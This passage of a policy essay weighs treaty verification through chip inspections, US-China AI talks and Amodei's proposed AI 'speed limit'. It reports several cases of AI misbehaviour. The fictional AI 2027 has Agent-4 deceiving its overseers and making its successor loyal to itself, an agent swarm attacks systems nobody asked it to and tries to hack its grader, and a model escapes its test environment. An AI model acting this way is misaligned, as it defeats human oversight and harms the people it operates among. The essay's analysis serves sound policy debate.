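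Narrow legal powers, public reporting and courts that can overrule inspectors would reduce the danger of abuse. Waiting would probably increase that danger, because if governments act only after dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers, chip inspections will no longer be enough, and governments may turn to surveillance closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

### What inspectors could find

The supply of AI chips is unusually easy to monitor because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry makes monitoring harder, but Scher and colleagues still think governments could do it.

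Chips already in use are harder to find. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find hidden clusters, and how long each cluster would take to train a model. The training times are extrapolated from their figures for 16 H100s. The last column is for a hypothetical model that needs a thousand times as much computing as the treaty allows. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take.

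| Hidden H100s | Chance of discovery | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 4 months |

Someone cheating on a small scale could therefore technically violate the treaty quickly without coming close to building the most dangerous systems. The treaty can still work with some chips missing, as long as the research ban holds. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after four years 1,000 hidden chips could do in about five months what would now take them 32 years.

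Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables would prevent training while still letting finished models run. Special hardware could eventually let inspectors check chips remotely, but the best versions might take two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to be on site, or the chips would have to stay off.

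Scher and colleagues designed their system assuming that the models available in August 2025 could do little to advance AI research by themselves. That assumption is now much weaker, since AI agents do a growing share of the work at AI companies. If a permitted model can invent a better algorithm, inspectors have to examine what people ask it to do, which would bring them much closer to monitoring people. This problem is the strongest practical reason to doubt that the 2025 draft would still work as written.

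### How much cheating a treaty could survive

If every country stops trying to build superintelligence and can confirm that the others have stopped, no authoritarian state gets there first. The argument that restraint would let a dictator take over the world assumes that the dictator keeps building, so it applies to a verified halt only to the extent that someone cheats successfully. A treaty would not make China democratic, and the Chinese government could still use existing AI for surveillance.

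The table shows roughly how high the chance of a rival secretly building superintelligence despite a treaty could be before racing became the better choice. The calculation uses the earlier example's assumptions about losing control and rival dictatorship, and adds three more: a race always ends in superintelligence, a treaty that holds ends safely, and nothing else matters.

| Chance that the builder loses control | The home country has a 75% chance of winning a race | The home country is certain to win a race | Certain to win, and enforcement brings a 10% risk of tyranny |
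|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% | 27% |
| 10% | 39% | 18% | 10% |

In the last column, the tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and the 10 percent risk applies only if nobody cheats successfully.

Yudkowsky would prefer even a treaty that misses many violations to a race. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent would need much better inspections to prefer the treaty, especially if they are sure their own country would win. Uncertainty about who would win favours the treaty, because a dictator could also come out ahead in a race.

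The table assumes that the halt solves alignment, which favors the treaty. If the halt only halves the risk of losing control, from 10 percent to 5, and the home country then builds superintelligence, the tolerable chance of cheating falls from 18 percent to 10. Those figures apply when the home country is certain to win a race and there is no risk of tyranny. The table also assumes that nobody catches the cheat in time, which counts against the treaty. A country that noticed a secret project early could expose it, resume its own work or try to stop the project by force.

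How long a secret project needs may therefore matter more than whether every chip is registered. If it needs three years and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding it each year, it has a one-in-eight chance of going undetected. If it needs only four months, that chance rises to about 79 percent. Scher and colleagues considered the option of destroying all AI chips, which might force a cheat to spend a decade rebuilding the industry, but decided the loss of useful AI would be too great.

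### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are far from a treaty like this. Asia Times reported that before President Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race. They also expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI.

The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay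 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither country committed to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily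 tell whether a person or a program gave an order.

These steps resemble the early stages of a path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. It starts with joint declarations and research on verification, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits only after that. A reliable incident channel could reduce the danger of war even if they never negotiated limits, but neither side could rely on it to find out whether the other was secretly building superintelligence.

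Competition continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

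## Slowing down only as far as the lead allows

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a compromise between racing and restraint, which is to spend part of a lead on safety. Dario Amodei described a similar plan in an early interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He proposed using export controls to get perhaps two years ahead, then spending six months of that lead making AI safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

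At that rate, the leader uses a quarter of its lead for safety, so it would need to be four years ahead to gain one year for safety work.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with two endings. In the story, a system called Agent-4 does most of the AI research at OpenBrain, an American company, by autumn 2027. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A whistleblower tells the press. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

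In the race ending, the committee continues development and applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims and makes itself indispensable to the government and the army. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a sham peace between their countries. The United States keeps its lead throughout, but in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

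In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. This uses up most of the two-month lead. The government compensates by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which raises the company's share of the world's AI chips from about 20 to 50 percent. The new systems turn out to be aligned, but DeepCent's AI is not, and it secretly bargains away the Chinese government's interests for a share of the resources in space. People become rich and safe, though a small committee has controlled the most powerful technology in history.

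A couple of months are enough in the second ending because AI 2027 assumes alignment is that easy. The scenario acknowledges that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and it doesn't endorse many of the choices in it. If alignment had taken OpenBrain a year, the committee would have used up its lead long before it had a safe system. The ending also needs DeepCent to lose control of its AI, since an obedient Chinese superintelligence would have had no reason to make that bargain.

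### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. His essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, allowed for a slight moderation if democracies first denied autocracies the chips they needed. He went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

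Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

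He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models then could not coherently plan, deceive or attack anything, so looking for dangerous behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable.

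His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen in order.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
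3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of this would stop companies from training new models. The second step had support inside the industry before Amodei wrote about it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter asking for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Puel describes Anthropic's commitment as modest but the first that an AI lab had made without waiting for others. A month earlier, however, OpenAI had unilaterally paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

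### A year or two from a lead of months

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects pull ahead, which he thinks would be gravely dangerous. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

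Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put America's AI lead over China at three to six months in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated in January that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In November Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Outsiders can test only the models that companies release, so the gap between the best unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

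By most of these estimates, the lead is too short to provide one extra year, let alone two. Bessent's low estimate is nine months short of a year.

Export controls are meant to lengthen the American lead by slowing China. Suppose American companies could build critically capable AI in 18 months at full speed and China could in 24. The Americans could then delay by up to six months without falling behind. If chip controls cut China's pace to 80 percent of its normal speed, China would need 30 months, and the Americans could delay by up to a year.

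| American lead today | Longest delay if China keeps its pace | Chinese pace that allows a 12-month delay | Chinese pace that allows a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 70% | 50% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 80% | 57% |
| 7 months | 7 months | 83% | 60% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 100% | 71% |

These delays use up the whole lead. A government that wanted to keep some of it, as Amodei once suggested, would have to slow China further. A one-year delay looks achievable if new controls work well. A two-year delay would require new controls to cut China's pace by about 30 to 50 percent, beyond the effect of existing controls. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but companies may need the extra time before then.

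The follower's pace also depends partly on the leader's. Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models, or steal the models, have less to copy when American progress slows. The table doesn't account for this, so it probably understates how long the United States could wait.

A verified treaty would remove Amodei's limit, because if both countries slow down by the same proportion, the Americans stay ahead however long the slowdown lasts.

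Faster progress also changes what a six-month lead means. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double the speed, a six-month lead puts the leader as far ahead in ability as a one-year lead did before, but people still have only six months to study what they have built.

### Slowing down without knowing the lead

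Amodei's limit is harder to apply because no one knows exactly how long the lead is. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, each month of delay removes half a percentage point of extinction risk, and being overtaken adds 10 percentage points of lock-in risk. As before, *d* is how bad lock-in is compared with extinction.

| Length of the delay | Chance of being overtaken | Extinction risk removed | Lock-in risk added | Better than no delay if *d* is below |
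|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 1 point | 0 | Any value |
| 5 months | 25% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 1 |
| 8 months | 50% | 4 points | 5 points | 0.8 |

In this example, the first two months of delay add no lock-in risk, so people on both sides of the argument should want them. Extending the delay from two months to five removes another 1.5 points of extinction risk but adds 2.5 points of lock-in risk, which is worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.6. Someone who thinks dictatorship is half as bad as extinction (*d* = 0.5) should therefore accept some chance of being overtaken. A government that refuses any such chance either treats a Chinese lead as far worse than that or doubts that the extra months would do much good.

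Amodei has a good reason to be stricter than the example suggests. If a careless project takes the lead, its AI could also be misaligned, so the later months of delay might each remove less than half a point of risk.

He allows an exception to this limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A lead would then have no value, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares already believe.

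### A lead in chips instead of months

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people should count the American lead in computing power rather than the lead in research. American research is only a few months ahead, but the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that would take China years to erase. Slowing research would use up the research lead, but the United States would still have its chips.

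Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs may use for research, while people go on using AI as before. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because some research has to happen in sequence.

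If the same ratio holds for research alone, the American lab could match its rival with 29 percent of its own research computing. It could use 57 percent, twice as much as the rival, and still pull further ahead, leaving the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and defenders.

Parrack adds that pacing may not lose any time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. A slowdown would also give American labs time to protect their secrets. Without that protection, China could steal much of the lead overnight.

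This is the best reason to think that the United States could slow down for more than a few months without losing its lead, and it doesn't require a treaty. But Parrack recognises several ways it could fail. China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. If four American labs shared the country's computing power equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. Export controls might also break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

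A large supply of chips is useful in a long contest between similar systems. It would help less if one sudden discovery decided the outcome, and having nine times as many AI defenders would not help if nobody could trust them.

### The replies to the September essay

By Parekh's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's call within hours. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. President Trump posted repeatedly about the race on Truth Social. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right.

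That objection is strongest against an unlimited slowdown, which Amodei had ruled out. His critics in this camp need to show either that the lead is even shorter than he thinks or that the United States should not give up any of it. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, answers that people who expect pacing to hand China victory have misread what Beijing can do. Vagle compares their fear to that of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, although it was actually behind.

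Bauschard, who writes about education and teaches debate, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. A country can lead in the scores of its best model, in hacking, in robots or in the number of factories that use AI, and different countries may lead in each. If an American company released the best model in September and a Chinese company overtook it in October, neither country would conquer the other as a result. Bauschard argues that a lead matters if it lets one side do something on a large scale that the other can't counter, and if it lasts long enough to be used.

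He adds, much as Weisiger does, that a better model does not supply the factories an army needs. This weakens both the claim that a lead of a few months would bring military domination and the case for guarding every month of the American lead.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet seems to assume that China's AI will obey Beijing. This criticism is partly unfair, since Amodei allows that China's projects might either lose control of their AI or keep control and dominate. But the two dangers are partly alternatives, so adding the full danger of each overstates the total.

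Bauschard also asks whether the United States would control such powerful AI. He warns that the overwhelming lead Amodei regards as a cushion could provoke a preventive attack.

### The proposed speed limit

In the second essay Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He now wanted a law, and outlined five principles for companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
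- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or even a training run.
- Outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

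The waiting period would limit the pace of development. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor with no human understanding the process, and he thinks such a chain may soon be possible. He does not want to forbid AI from helping with research, which it has done in small ways for years.

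For the last principle, he had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh reports that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, prefers the cap. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but says the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over which ones are dangerous. A cap is more practical because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger, but it slows careful and careless research alike.

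Lifland and his colleagues also modelled how much time the measures would gain. Their figures are medians from very wide ranges, and the calculation for the law assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
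| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A delay of five months fits within the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks the United States may have, but is longer than Bessent's lowest estimate of three months. It is also at least seven months short of one extra year. The remaining months would have to come from a longer wait, from the government's power to hold models back, or from China slowing down.

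According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain it. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills. Mowshowitz agrees with him about China but doubts that careful management can make the risks of superintelligence as small as Amodei says.

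Lifland doubts it too, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

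Lifland's fallback is thus much the same as Amodei's main plan, but they disagree about whether to try for a deal first. Pausing for talks uses up some of the lead, and if the talks failed after six months, little or none might be left for safety research. That is a bad gamble if a year or two of research would be enough. If the work needs ten years, the lead would be too short anyway, so the gamble risks much less.

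### What the companies have done

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month.

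Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's lead.

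Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run can start later with better methods. By this estimate, the company has given up a lot of its lead to slow the world down very little, as Holden Karnofsky expected of a company that holds back alone. A law would delay every American company by the same amount of time, so none would lose ground to another.

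Anthropic also wanted to use the delay to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior people. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

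The first step of the September plan has made the most progress. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators have begun working inside the company. The heads of the AI companies have also signed a White House accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, advocates similar steps across the industry.

Parekh reports that OpenAI again paused training its most capable models in September. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits as they proved that their safeguards worked. Parekh notes that the plan has no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement.

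The day before both essays appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
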